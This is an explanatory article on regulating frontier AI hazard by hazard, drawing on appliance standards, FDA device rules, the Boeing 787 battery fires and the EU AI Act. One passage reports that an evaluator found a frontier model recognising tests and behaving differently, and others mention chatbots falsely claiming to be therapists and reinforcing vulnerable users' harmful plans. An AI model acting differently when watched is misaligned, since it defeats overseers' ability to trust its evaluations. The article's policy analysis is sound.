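# Regulating Frontier AI Hazard by Hazard: Matching Each Risk to Required Evidence

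## What it means to require evidence for each hazard

In hazard-by-hazard regulation, a regulator or an expert committee lists the ways one type of product can hurt people and, for each one, sets the tests the product must pass before the maker can sell it. Rules for household appliances largely work this way, as do special controls, the requirements that the US Food and Drug Administration matches to the known risks of one type of medical device.

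Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, is a harder case. A list of hazards with a test for each seems an obvious place to start, but it is unclear whether a method used for kettles will also work for models that can write software, discuss symptoms and operate a web browser. That depends largely on the details of the rules.

### One entry in the table

The basic vocabulary comes from engineering. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a guide for people who draft safety standards, *Safety aspects* (2014). It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The mains voltage inside an electric kettle is a hazard even if nobody ever touches a live part. Engineers often name a hazard after its origin or the injury they expect from it, as in "electric shock hazard",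 an example from IEC's vocabulary (2013).

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The EU AI Act defines it the same way, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. ISO/IEC break the probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the harmful event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A bare live wire sealed inside a kettle's base is the same hazard as one on its handle, but a much lower risk. Everyday writing about AI often uses "risk" for what an engineer would call a hazard. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential ones.

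Safeguards are measures that lower risk, and ISO/IEC rank them in a fixed order. Designers should first try to remove the hazard from the product, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. This ranking applies fairly well to AI. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is a guard, while keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data is closer to removing the hazard by design.

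Required evidence is what the maker must provide under the rule for a given hazard, such as a test, a study or a document. The pass mark is the result the evidence must show for the hazard to count as dealt with.

For a kettle with an earthed metal body, the terms form one row of a table, shown here as a column. The figures come from the 2004 wording of IEC's general standard for household appliances, which Malaysia adopted unchanged as Standards Malaysia's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2005).

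| Part of the entry | Electric kettle |
|---|---|
| Trigger (which products the entry covers) | Portable household appliances with an earthed body |
| Hazard | Electric shock |
| Safeguard | Insulation between the live parts and anything a person can touch |
| Required evidence | A measurement of leakage current and a high-voltage test of the insulation |
| Pass mark | At most 0.75 milliamperes of leakage; no breakdown during one minute at 1,000 volts |
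| Consequence of failing | No sale, where a regulator has made the standard compulsory |

The procedure is specific. The tester runs the kettle at 1.15 times its rated power for as long as the harshest conditions of normal use would last. The tester then measures how much current leaks from the supply to the metal a user could touch, and to a piece of foil, no larger than 20 by 10 centimetres, laid against the plastic surfaces. The tester then disconnects the kettle and immediately applies 1,000 volts across its basic insulation, roughly four times the voltage of a European socket.

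This table has no separate row for risk because whoever set the pass mark had already accounted for it in deciding that 0.75 milliamperes of leakage current was low enough. That decision combines a fact about electricity and the human body with a judgement about how much danger people will accept. ISO/IEC acknowledge this judgement by defining tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The limit also varies by product and country. Double-insulated appliances may leak only 0.25 milliamperes, stationary earthed appliances with motors may leak 3.5, and India and the United States have some limits of their own.

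### Four kinds of rule

A rule about a hazard has to fix something in advance, but different rules can fix different things. One rule in the appliance standard fixes the technique. If an appliance relies on double insulation for safety, a user must be unable to touch any part that lacks double or reinforced insulation from the live parts. An inspector can check this with a standard probe in a few minutes. The drawback is that a maker with a better technique has to ask for an exception. The standard allows testers to examine an unusual construction against the intent of the requirements and accept it if it meets that intent equally well.

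The leakage limit specifies a measurable result and leaves open how to achieve it. ISO/IEC advise drafters to prefer this form where possible. In their example, a standard for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h should give its maximum stopping distance rather than describe its brakes. A rule of this kind should list the risks, set a clear performance requirement for each safeguard, and give a detailed method for checking that the product meets each requirement. The table has the same structure, which works only if somebody knows what to measure.

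Where nobody knows that yet, a rule can prescribe a process. ISO/IEC tells the committees that draft standards to decide early who will assess the risks. A committee can assess specific, known hazards itself, or it can leave the work to the manufacturer, who then identifies the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, looks for hazards, estimates each risk and reduces it until it is tolerable. A well-known version for AI is the voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapted it for developers of large models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Among other things, they advise developers to keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure, which a table of measured results would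 leave out. The drawback of prescribing a process is that two companies can follow the same steps and reach different conclusions about what is tolerable.

The remaining option is for the regulator to specify a claim and require the developer to argue for it. A rule might require a company to show that its model, with the filters and access limits around it, gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The company chooses the evidence and explains why it is enough. Engineers call the result a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the reviewer, who must judge whether the argument is sound without a number to compare with a limit.

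Real rulebooks mix these forms, usually depending on how much people know. A rule can name a technique only after engineers have found one that works, and a numerical limit makes sense only if the number tracks the harm. When neither condition holds, regulators can only require a process or an argument. They can still attach these to a listed hazard, but the entry is then weaker than the kettle's because it doesn't specify in advance what result is good enough.

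### A product without one intended use

The kettle's list of hazards is manageable because everyone knows what a kettle is for. ISO/IEC defines intended use as use in line with the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, with generally understood patterns of usage. Drafters must also consider misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour. The appliance standard still shortens the list by generally excluding unsupervised use by young children, children playing with the appliance, equipment for purely industrial purposes, and places with corrosive or explosive air.

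Requiring evidence for each hazard is hard with a general-purpose AI model. An AI model is a computer program, now usually one that has learned patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some models are narrow, such as those that play chess or rank search results. The European Commission explains that a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

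The developer of a general-purpose model often supplies a component that other firms build into their own products. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers offer their models through channels not tied to any particular sector, so the same model can end up in many applications, some of them safety-critical. The developer who runs the tests may not know what most of those applications will be.

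Appliance engineers have faced a milder form of this problem. The IEC publishes a separate supplement for each type of appliance, but some household machines do several jobs and fall under several supplements. Testers then apply the relevant supplement to each function in turn, as far as is reasonable, and consider how one function affects another. This works for a machine with three functions but is unlikely to work for a language model, whose functions nobody can count. Regulators could instead regulate each finished product for its intended use and leave the model itself unregulated. That is appealing for a tool that reads X-rays, but it does less about a hazard that the model brings to every product built on it, such as an ability to help with cyberattacks.

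The comparison fits AI agents even less well. These are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning, using tools and acting on their surroundings, with little or no human oversight. Developers build them by adding software, known as scaffolding, that gives a model things like a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. A person states the goal in ordinary language, and the model plans a step, carries it out with a tool, takes in the result and plans again. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the important difference from earlier generative AI is that agents can act, with direct effects on their environment and the systems they connect to. For example, an agent can delete the wrong folder itself, while a chatbot can only recommend deleting it to a person.

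The European Commission takes the view that the AI Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model also cover agents. A table of hazards for general-purpose models therefore has to include hazards that arise from whatever people connect those models to.

### Where a table of hazards can fail

One way to regulate frontier AI is to list its hazards, require evidence for each and set a pass mark for that evidence. The list, the evidence and how long a pass lasts each have their own weaknesses, and fixing one does little to fix the others. For example, adding hazards to the list does not improve a bad test for a hazard already on it.

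The list of hazards may be incomplete. ISO/IEC warn that "safe" means protected only from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. The list for kettles keeps growing. Clause 12 of the general appliance standard was marked "Void" in the 2004 text. IEC (2020) filled it with requirements for metal-ion batteries, and the contents page of the current IEC kettle standard lists a clause 12 on charging them. IEC (2024) also added requirements for the strength of kettle handles and for remote operation. The drafters never treated the list as closed, so an appliance that meets every requirement in the text may still fail if testers find another feature that makes it less safe.

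Committees can keep a list of hazards current for a product that changes slowly, such as a kettle. With frontier models, Anderljung and colleagues argued, dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, so a developer may release a model without knowing what belongs on its list. Some hazards have been discovered only through use. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues report that language models have been involved in suicides and other incidents among psychologically vulnerable people, in some cases by supporting their harmful beliefs and plans. They want researchers to work on fast, broad searches before release for risks the developer does not know about, which is a different task from checking a model against a list of known hazards.

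The evidence may also fail to show what people take it to show. A test's validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. Leakage current is a good measure because the current itself causes the injury. Tests of AI models are seldom linked so directly to the harm. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models trained further to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as offering unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so anyone relying on the benchmarks would have missed the difference.

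Another problem with testing AI is that some frontier models, unlike appliances, can recognise a test and behave differently when they do. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model commented so often on being tested that Apollo concluded its results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

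Finally, a passing result may no longer apply when the product or its use changes. The result for one kettle can stand for others of the same design, and a kettle's use stays the same for years. A model's developer may update it after release, and another company may train it further on its own data or give it tools that it lacked during the test. If the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it works, anyone with the skill and computing power can alter it. The Singapore Consensus notes that results can depend substantially on the configuration tested, and it calls for evaluators to record the system version, the environment, the success criteria and the effort made to draw out the model's abilities. Anderljung and colleagues had already recommended repeating the risk assessment when significant new information about a released model's capabilities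 emerges, since new techniques can make the same model more capable than it was at launch. The use can also change while the model stays the same. People who started using a chatbot for help with letters may begin asking it about chest pains, and the earlier test results, even if accurate, don't cover that use.

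## How medical-device and aviation rules match risks to tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how to regulate a medical device based partly on how dangerous it is and partly on how well it is understood. The second criterion is more useful for AI. In device law, whether a product is understood well enough to list its hazards is a legal question, and the answer determines how a company can bring it to market.

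### Three classes of device

FDA (2021) sets out the classes in its rule on new types of device. A device belongs in class I if general controls are enough to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. General controls are the usual duties of device makers, such as registering their products, keeping records and not mislabelling them. A device belongs in class II if general controls are not enough but there is "sufficient information to establish special controls" that provide this assurance. Special controls can be performance standards, tests, patient registries, guidelines or surveillance after the device goes on sale.

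A device belongs in class III if that information does not exist and the device supports life, is substantially important for preventing damage to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A device that meets none of these three criteria can go into class I even when information is limited. Each class III product needs its own approval, based on evidence for that product. The maker must describe its manufacturing methods and facilities in full, and the FDA often inspects before approving. After approval, the maker submits annual reports.

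By law, any type of device that was not on the market before May 28, 1976 automatically starts in class III, whatever its level of risk, and stays there until the FDA acts. The maker therefore has to show that enough is known about a new product to justify lighter regulation, and the FDA can apply its strictest treatment without first proving that the product is dangerous.

### The De Novo route

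A maker of a new type of device can try to move it out of class III by the De Novo route. The maker must first show that no comparable device is on the market. It can do this by asking the FDA to clear the device by comparison with an existing one and being refused, or by searching for similar devices and explaining how its own differs from each.

The maker then writes the first draft of the hazard list. In its request, it must summarise the probable health risks that it knows of or reasonably should know of, and propose a way to mitigate each one. If it wants the device placed in class II, it must propose special controls for each risk. Where a mitigation relies on a test or a label, the maker must cite the pages with the supporting data. The request must also include the studies themselves (with any negative or inconclusive results), a hazard analysis for any software, and an argument that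 the probable benefits outweigh the probable injuries. If an ongoing study produces new safety information, the maker must add it to the request.

The FDA has 15 days to check that the request is complete. If it misses that deadline, the request goes forward anyway. The FDA has 120 days from receipt to grant or decline the request. Reviewers can ask for more data, and if the maker does not answer fully within 180 days, the FDA treats the request as withdrawn. Inspectors can visit the facilities where the maker collected its data. The FDA can decline the request if the device does not meet the criteria for class I or II, if a necessary study did not follow its protocol, or if the maker makes significant, unsolicited changes to the device's technology during the review. The last condition would be difficult for an AI company that updates its model every few weeks.

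When the FDA grants a request, it creates a new device type with its own special controls. The next maker can use a shorter procedure, the 510(k), and show substantial equivalence, meaning that its device is close enough to one already on the market. The first applicant's draft, as revised by the FDA, therefore binds its competitors. This is sensible because the company with the most data about a new product drafts the list. The company has a reason to do it properly, because the alternative is class III, but it also has a reason to leave out a hazard that it can't test for. A lot therefore depends on how reviewers apply the words "should reasonably be known".

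### One order in full

Caption Health, a maker of ultrasound software, took this route with a program that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The FDA received the request on September 28, 2022, and granted it 149 days later, on February 24, 2023. The agency's rule allows 30 days for publishing a notice of such an order, but it did not add the result to the Code of Federal Regulations, as 21 CFR 892.2055, until June 17, 2026.

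The order, published in the Federal Register as *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), covers Caption's program and other software that uses machine learning to produce measurements from medical images and comes with a predetermined change control plan. This plan is an agreement with the FDA on what the maker may modify later and how it will test the result. The FDA identified three risks to health.

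| Identified risk | Measures matched to it |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate output leads to incomplete or suboptimal diagnosis or treatment | Design verification and validation; labelling |
| A change made under the plan causes inaccurate output, in the software's existing functions or in planned new ones | Documentation of the planned changes and of how the maker will test them; an assessment of the risks of those changes; parts of the design validation; labelling about the plan |
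| Users misunderstand a change and misuse the software | The same documentation and risk assessment; labelling about the plan |

These are hazards in the engineering sense, because the FDA attaches no probabilities to them. Two of the three are on the list only because of the plan to change the software after the product is first sold.

Most of the evidence comes under design verification and validation. The maker describes the algorithm, its limitations and its training data, including how people labelled it. The maker then reports performance tests on data independent of any used in training or development, because software can do well on cases it has already seen but poorly on new ones. The test data must include enough cases from each important subgroup, such as patients with other diseases or images taken in different ways, to estimate performance in that subgroup with a confidence interval.

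A confidence interval is the range of true values that fits reasonably well with a test result. Suppose a program is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, including 27 of the 30 who have a certain heart-rhythm disorder. Its accuracy is 90 percent in both groups, but the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 88 to 92 percent for all 1,000 patients and from about 74 to 97 percent for the 30. A reader given only the average could not tell that the test provides very little information about patients with the disorder.

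The FDA also gives examples of acceptable measures. For a program that draws the outline of a heart chamber, one is the Dice coefficient, which compares the program's outline A with an expert's outline B:

Dice = 2 × (area shared by A and B) ÷ (area of A + area of B)

A Dice coefficient of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. Another measure is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point on either outline lies from the other. A good outline with one stray spike can have a high Dice coefficient and a large Hausdorff distance, so it helps to have both. For a program that reports a number, a Bland-Altman plot shows each patient's difference between the program's reading and a reference method's, plotted against the average of the two. A reviewer can see whether the program tends to read high, or whether its errors grow in patients with weak hearts.

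None of these measures has a set pass mark. A reviewer who sees a Dice coefficient of 0.88 has to decide whether that is good enough for the purpose, whereas an appliance tester who reads 0.8 milliamperes knows that the kettle has failed. A later product that differs technically from its predecessor has to be as safe and effective as a device already on the market, which gives reviewers a rough standard. For the first product of its type, the FDA's reviewers decide what evidence is sufficient.

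How closely tests are matched to risks also varies from order to order. In 2018 the FDA classified software that scans medical images for urgent cases and alerts a clinician. FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) lists five risks, from missing an urgent scan to clinicians treating an alert as a diagnosis. Its table gives "certain" validation activities and "certain" labelling as the measures for all five, so it doesn't show which test addresses which risk.

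The matching is much tighter for a device that measures how patients under general anaesthesia respond to pain. FDA (2026) matched electric shock to electrical safety testing, and adverse tissue reactions to an evaluation of the materials that touch the patient. For wrong output from the software, it relied on a combination of clinical tests, non-clinical tests, software checks and labelling. In an order published the same day, on software that labels anatomy in ultrasound images, the only measure against use by people without the necessary expertise is the product's labelling, which ISO/IEC's guide would rank last. The FDA's tests tend to be most specific where the hazard is physical, and it relies more on the label where the hazard lies in what a person does with the output, as most of a chatbot's hazards do.

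### From class III to class II

A device type can also move to class II after years on the market. The FDA approved MelaFind in 2011 and Nevisense in 2017, both as class III products. MelaFind images a suspicious mole in several wavelengths of light, and Nevisense measures the skin's electrical impedance. Each gives a dermatologist extra information for deciding whether to biopsy. In March 2026 the FDA moved both into class II.

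FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) lists seven risks: false results; use error; device failure; injury from electricity, heat, moving parts or light; interference with other devices, such as implants; adverse tissue reactions; and infection. The agency identified them using data from MelaFind's approval file, published studies that included Nevisense's main trial, and its own public databases of device problems and recalls. The law lets FDA reuse certain data from an approval file after six years.

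At a panel meeting in July 2022, most of the FDA's outside advisers thought there was too little information to establish special controls, and they wanted to know more about how the devices performed in real-world use. The FDA replied that it did not need real-world data before setting special controls, that the De Novo provisions allow a list based on a single device, and that these devices only advise a doctor. The legal point is fair, but it does not address the panel's concern about how little was known. Whether there is "sufficient information" is a judgement on which the agency and its own experts can disagree after reading the same record.

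The FDA changed the order in response to the panel's doubts. It now requires makers to keep collecting data after sale, unless it finds the earlier data sufficient. It expects a maker to enrol the first patient within six months of agreeing a protocol and all patients within 36 months. The FDA also added a minimum for sensitivity, the share of dangerous lesions that the device flags. Testing must show at least 90 percent sensitivity for lesions with high metastatic potential, meaning those likely to spread, unless the maker gives a clinical justification for a lower figure.

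A device that flagged every mole would have perfect sensitivity, so the maker must also justify its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it does not flag. The maker must show, too, that doctors characterise lesions more accurately with the device than without it, which is closer to what patients care about than sensitivity or specificity. One commenter wanted the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 90 percent, but the FDA did not add that requirement. Under a literal reading, a device could meet the rule by catching 90 of 100 dangerous lesions, even though that result is compatible with a true sensitivity of 82 or 83 percent.

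This list was possible partly because of experience and partly because the FDA defined the device type narrowly. The type covers prescription devices for physicians trained in skin cancer, used on a lesion that already looks suspicious and never as the sole basis for a diagnosis. It excludes general screening and phone apps for the public. An algorithm that kept learning during use would very likely raise new safety questions and could then fall outside the type. Panel members had worried about performance drifting over time, and the FDA largely answered that MelaFind and Nevisense have fixed algorithms.

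### Generative AI at the FDA

The scope of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, is much harder to limit. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none was a generative AI device. The agency has not yet decided what evidence it would want for such a device.

The FDA gets advice from its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that does not make rules. The committee first met in 2024 to discuss generative AI devices and met again in 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, according to MedTech Dive. At the 2025 meeting, experts raised concerns about people turning to unregulated chatbots for mental health support. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

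In a paper for the committee, FDA staff described products that give unbounded outputs and rely on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that change quickly and may not be medical devices themselves. FDA staff also listed scientific challenges in a set of slides, starting with the difficulty of defining a product's intended use when its inputs and outputs are open-ended. This is the same general-purpose problem, but within a single sector where the FDA has decades of practice and a law built around intended use.

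On August 18, 2026, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the paper, says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy change and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers. The paper contains 26 questions, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

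The FDA has floated the idea of assessing generative AI medical devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. It accepts that methods built for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices, because nobody can test every input they might receive. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes an alternative in which a device would first take a kind of exam covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and how well its abilities carry over to different populations. Some real-world testing would follow, which could range from a review of past cases to a shadow deployment, where the device runs in a working clinic without affecting anyone's care. The pass mark might be the performance of a median clinician or the consensus of a qualified panel. The FDA notes that someone would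 still have to decide whether to compare the device with generalists or specialists.

The analogy with doctors is imperfect. Licensing exams work for people because medicine has long experience of how those who pass perform on everything the exam left out. There is no such experience with language models, whose strengths and weaknesses often differ from a human's. The clinical stage might make up for some of this, depending on how long it lasts and how many unusual cases turn up.

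The FDA also still relies on intended use. Under the competency approach, evaluators would test the final product as configured for users, not the underlying foundation model, according to the paper as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily provide information about the model in confidential files. A medical firm that builds on another developer's model may not know how it works, and the files would help only if developers chose to fill them in.

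The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. A pilot programme called TEMPO already does something similar by exempting digital health companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. A class II device goes on sale only after the information has been gathered and the list written, whereas patients in TEMPO use the product while companies are still collecting the information. That may be reasonable for a pilot that regulators watch closely, but it gives up much of the protection that the class III default provides.

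Patients, providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments on the paper when the comment period closed on October 19 (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Meanwhile, the FDA has given "breakthrough" status to a handful of generative tools, which speeds up its work with a company but is not permission to sell. These include tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and another report-drafting program announced by Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Each of these has a fairly narrow job. General chatbots, which people often consult about their health, are outside the FDA's remit for now.

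### The Boeing 787 battery

In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each aircraft design against a standing set of airworthiness rules. If those rules lack adequate safety standards for a novel or unusual design feature, 14 CFR 21.16 has the FAA write special conditions that provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the standing rules. The rest of the aircraft still goes through the ordinary process.

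For the 787, Boeing chose large rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, which store more energy for their weight than the older nickel-cadmium type but can fail more violently. A cell that gets too hot can enter thermal runaway, in which its own chemical reactions produce heat faster than the cell can shed it. The FAA addressed this hazard in its special conditions of 2007, six years before it caused any trouble in service. The conditions required, among other things, a battery design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure, and Boeing had to show that it had dealt with the hazard.

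On January 7, 2013, cleaners at Boston's Logan airport noticed smoke in a parked Japan Airlines 787. One battery cell had gone into thermal runaway, which spread to the cells next to it. Nine days later, a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 overheated in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The FAA grounded the 787 the same day, and authorities elsewhere followed.

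The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the Boston fire in 2014. During development, the battery's maker had driven a nail into a cell to create a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, but it did not catch fire or set off the cells beside it. Boeing therefore assumed in its safety assessment that an internal short circuit would stay within one cell, and that only overcharging could start a fire. It estimated that a cell would vent, or release its hot contents, less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had two such events in fewer than 100,000 flight hours, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

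The figure of 10 million hours came from analysis, not observation, and relied on a poorly supported assumption about how short circuits behave. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigated the Takamatsu landing, found that the development test had not properly reproduced how the battery was installed on the aircraft, so engineers underestimated the effects of a short circuit. The US board blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst of those effects, and the FAA for not noticing that omission during certification.

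This case suggests that a good list of hazards and requirements is not enough. The FAA had picked the right hazard and written a demanding requirement for it. A reviewer might have helped by asking whether driving a nail into a test battery fairly represented a short circuit in an installed one. Evaluators of AI models face a similar question when they test a model without the tools and software its users will give it.

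Boeing added insulation between the 787's battery cells and put the battery in a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. The plane was flying passengers again within about four months. The engineers didn't know for certain why the cells had shorted, but they assumed a cell would fail again and designed for that. In January 2014, a cell failed on a parked 787 at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the damage stayed inside the enclosure.

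### What these rules need from a product

Regulators can sometimes restrict a product to a specific use, as the FDA did when it limited the melanoma devices to trained physicians and suspicious lesions. That works when the maker sells a product for one job and the buyer has little reason to use it for another. Such a restriction would be much harder to enforce for a general-purpose model, because people would still ask a chatbot about suspicious moles even if its developer declared that it was not for medical advice.

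Knowledge of how a product fails is harder to produce on demand. The FDA drew its list for the melanoma devices from 15 years of files, studies and problem reports about devices whose algorithms stayed fixed. The FAA could draw on what chemists already knew about lithium cells, but Boeing still misjudged how far a short circuit would spread. A frontier model may be on the market for a few months before its developer replaces it, so the record of failures is always partly about models that people no longer use.

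The harm also has to be visible for anyone to correct the list of hazards. A pathologist can examine a mole under a microscope, so a missed melanoma can eventually count against the device that missed it. Battery smoke in a cabin is hard to overlook, and investigators can take the battery apart afterwards. When a chatbot talks someone out of seeing a doctor, there is often no report and no one whose job it is to look for one. For the gravest hazards of frontier models, such as help with a biological weapon, a regulator can't wait for a record of harm to build up. It has to rely on substitute tests, which may be no better than the nail test for batteries.

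## How the EU AI Act assesses high-risk systems

When the FDA creates a new category of medical device, it lists the risks of that category and matches each one to some form of evidence. In the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, legislators instead listed the uses of AI that need close control and the qualities, such as accuracy and human oversight, that a system for those uses must have. They left the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, to find the hazards, choose the tests and set the pass marks.

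The provider must put the system through a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. A program that ranks job applicants is a useful example because its main hazard, discrimination, is well known but hard to measure. The rules for such programs take effect in December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well the procedure works.

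### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under one of the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. Or it may be intended for use in one of the eight areas of Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Legislators judged the risk of each use in advance, so nobody estimates the risk of the individual system at this stage.

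Annex III covers analysing and filtering job applications, including CV screening, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines*. The European Commission's *Employment* page includes automated job matching and ranking tools among its examples. Such tools may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed area is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement itself, but it must document its reasons before sale and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify for this exemption. The ranking program almost certainly would not, since the European Commission refuses the exemption to a similar system whose recommendations directly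 affect which candidates employers see. Having a recruiter review the ranking would not help much. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission takes the view in draft guidelines that human involvement alone does not change the classification.

### What the provider has to do

The requirements are in Articles 8 to 15. Article 8 is a general duty to meet the others, and Article 9 covers the provider's own risk management. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also estimate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against the risks it has identified, and update the analysis with data it gathers after sale. The order of preference for these measures is close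 to ISO/IEC's, with design changes first and information for users last.

Article 9 comes close to requiring evidence for each hazard. The remaining risk "associated with each hazard" must be "judged to be acceptable", and so must the overall risk of the system. Before sale, the provider must also test the system against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit its intended purpose. Defining the thresholds beforehand is useful because it stops a company from choosing ones that its system has already met. But Article 9 does not list the hazards, set values for the thresholds, or specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable.

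The remaining articles cover documentation and specific qualities of the system. Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 11 requires a technical file, and Article 12 requires automatic logs. Under Article 13, the provider must explain the system's abilities and limits to the deployer (the organisation that uses it, here the employer). Article 14 requires a design that lets a person understand the output, override it and stop the system. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, cybersecurity and robustness (working properly despite errors or unusual inputs).

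*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 down into 87 requirements. Four raters judged that 27 of these mainly address a source of risk specific to AI, 40 mainly prescribe a process, and 20 mainly prescribe a document. They put all 18 requirements in Article 9 in the process category. The exact split is uncertain because the raters shared an employer and a professional background, and they agreed least about which requirements address AI risks.

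The same researchers identified 40 sources of risk in the text, including unrepresentative data, data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and automation bias (people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output). This is probably the closest thing to a hazard list that anyone can extract from these articles. But an entry such as "insufficient accuracy" describes a defect in the system, not how it could hurt someone. Poor accuracy may be harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs and very serious in one that decides who gets an interview, so the provider still has to work out how the defect could cause harm.

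### Who checks the evidence

The provider collects its evidence in the technical file. Annex IV of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the file's contents, including the system's intended purpose, design, training data, test results, risk management and plan for monitoring after sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

Article 43 then determines who assesses the file. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, every Annex III system outside biometrics goes through internal control, in which the provider does the assessment and no outsider has to read the file before the system goes on sale. Under *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical file to see whether the AI system complies, and confirms that its development process and monitoring after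 sale match the file.

The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. This procedure, set out on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, is far more demanding. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, with full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model and its parameters. It must give detailed reasons if it refuses a certificate, and it carries out periodic audits after granting one.

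Providers of biometric systems can choose between the two procedures only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that fill in the law's details) or the Commission's substitute specifications. If neither exists, they must use a notified body. A face-recognition system therefore faces stricter scrutiny in that case, while the provider of a recruitment program still assesses its own program, with less guidance. For AI in products covered by Annex I, assessors check the AI requirements as part of the procedure that product law already prescribes.

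After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system's compliance, and adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. On the applicant-ranking program, the marking means that the provider has examined its own evidence and found it sufficient. The provider also registers most Annex III systems in an EU database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a continuously learning system are exempt if the provider planned and documented them at the outset.

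### Standards and the new timetable

Harmonised standards are supposed to make the Act's requirements more definite. EU law on electrical equipment already works this way: it sets general safety aims, and the European version of IEC's appliance standard supplies figures such as the limit on a kettle's leakage current. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Providers may use other methods, but they must then justify them without the presumption.

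The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards. The first draft released for public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management. The programme also includes a standard on managing bias. Schnitzer and colleagues described the standards as still unfinished in May 2026, with a risk of further delay.

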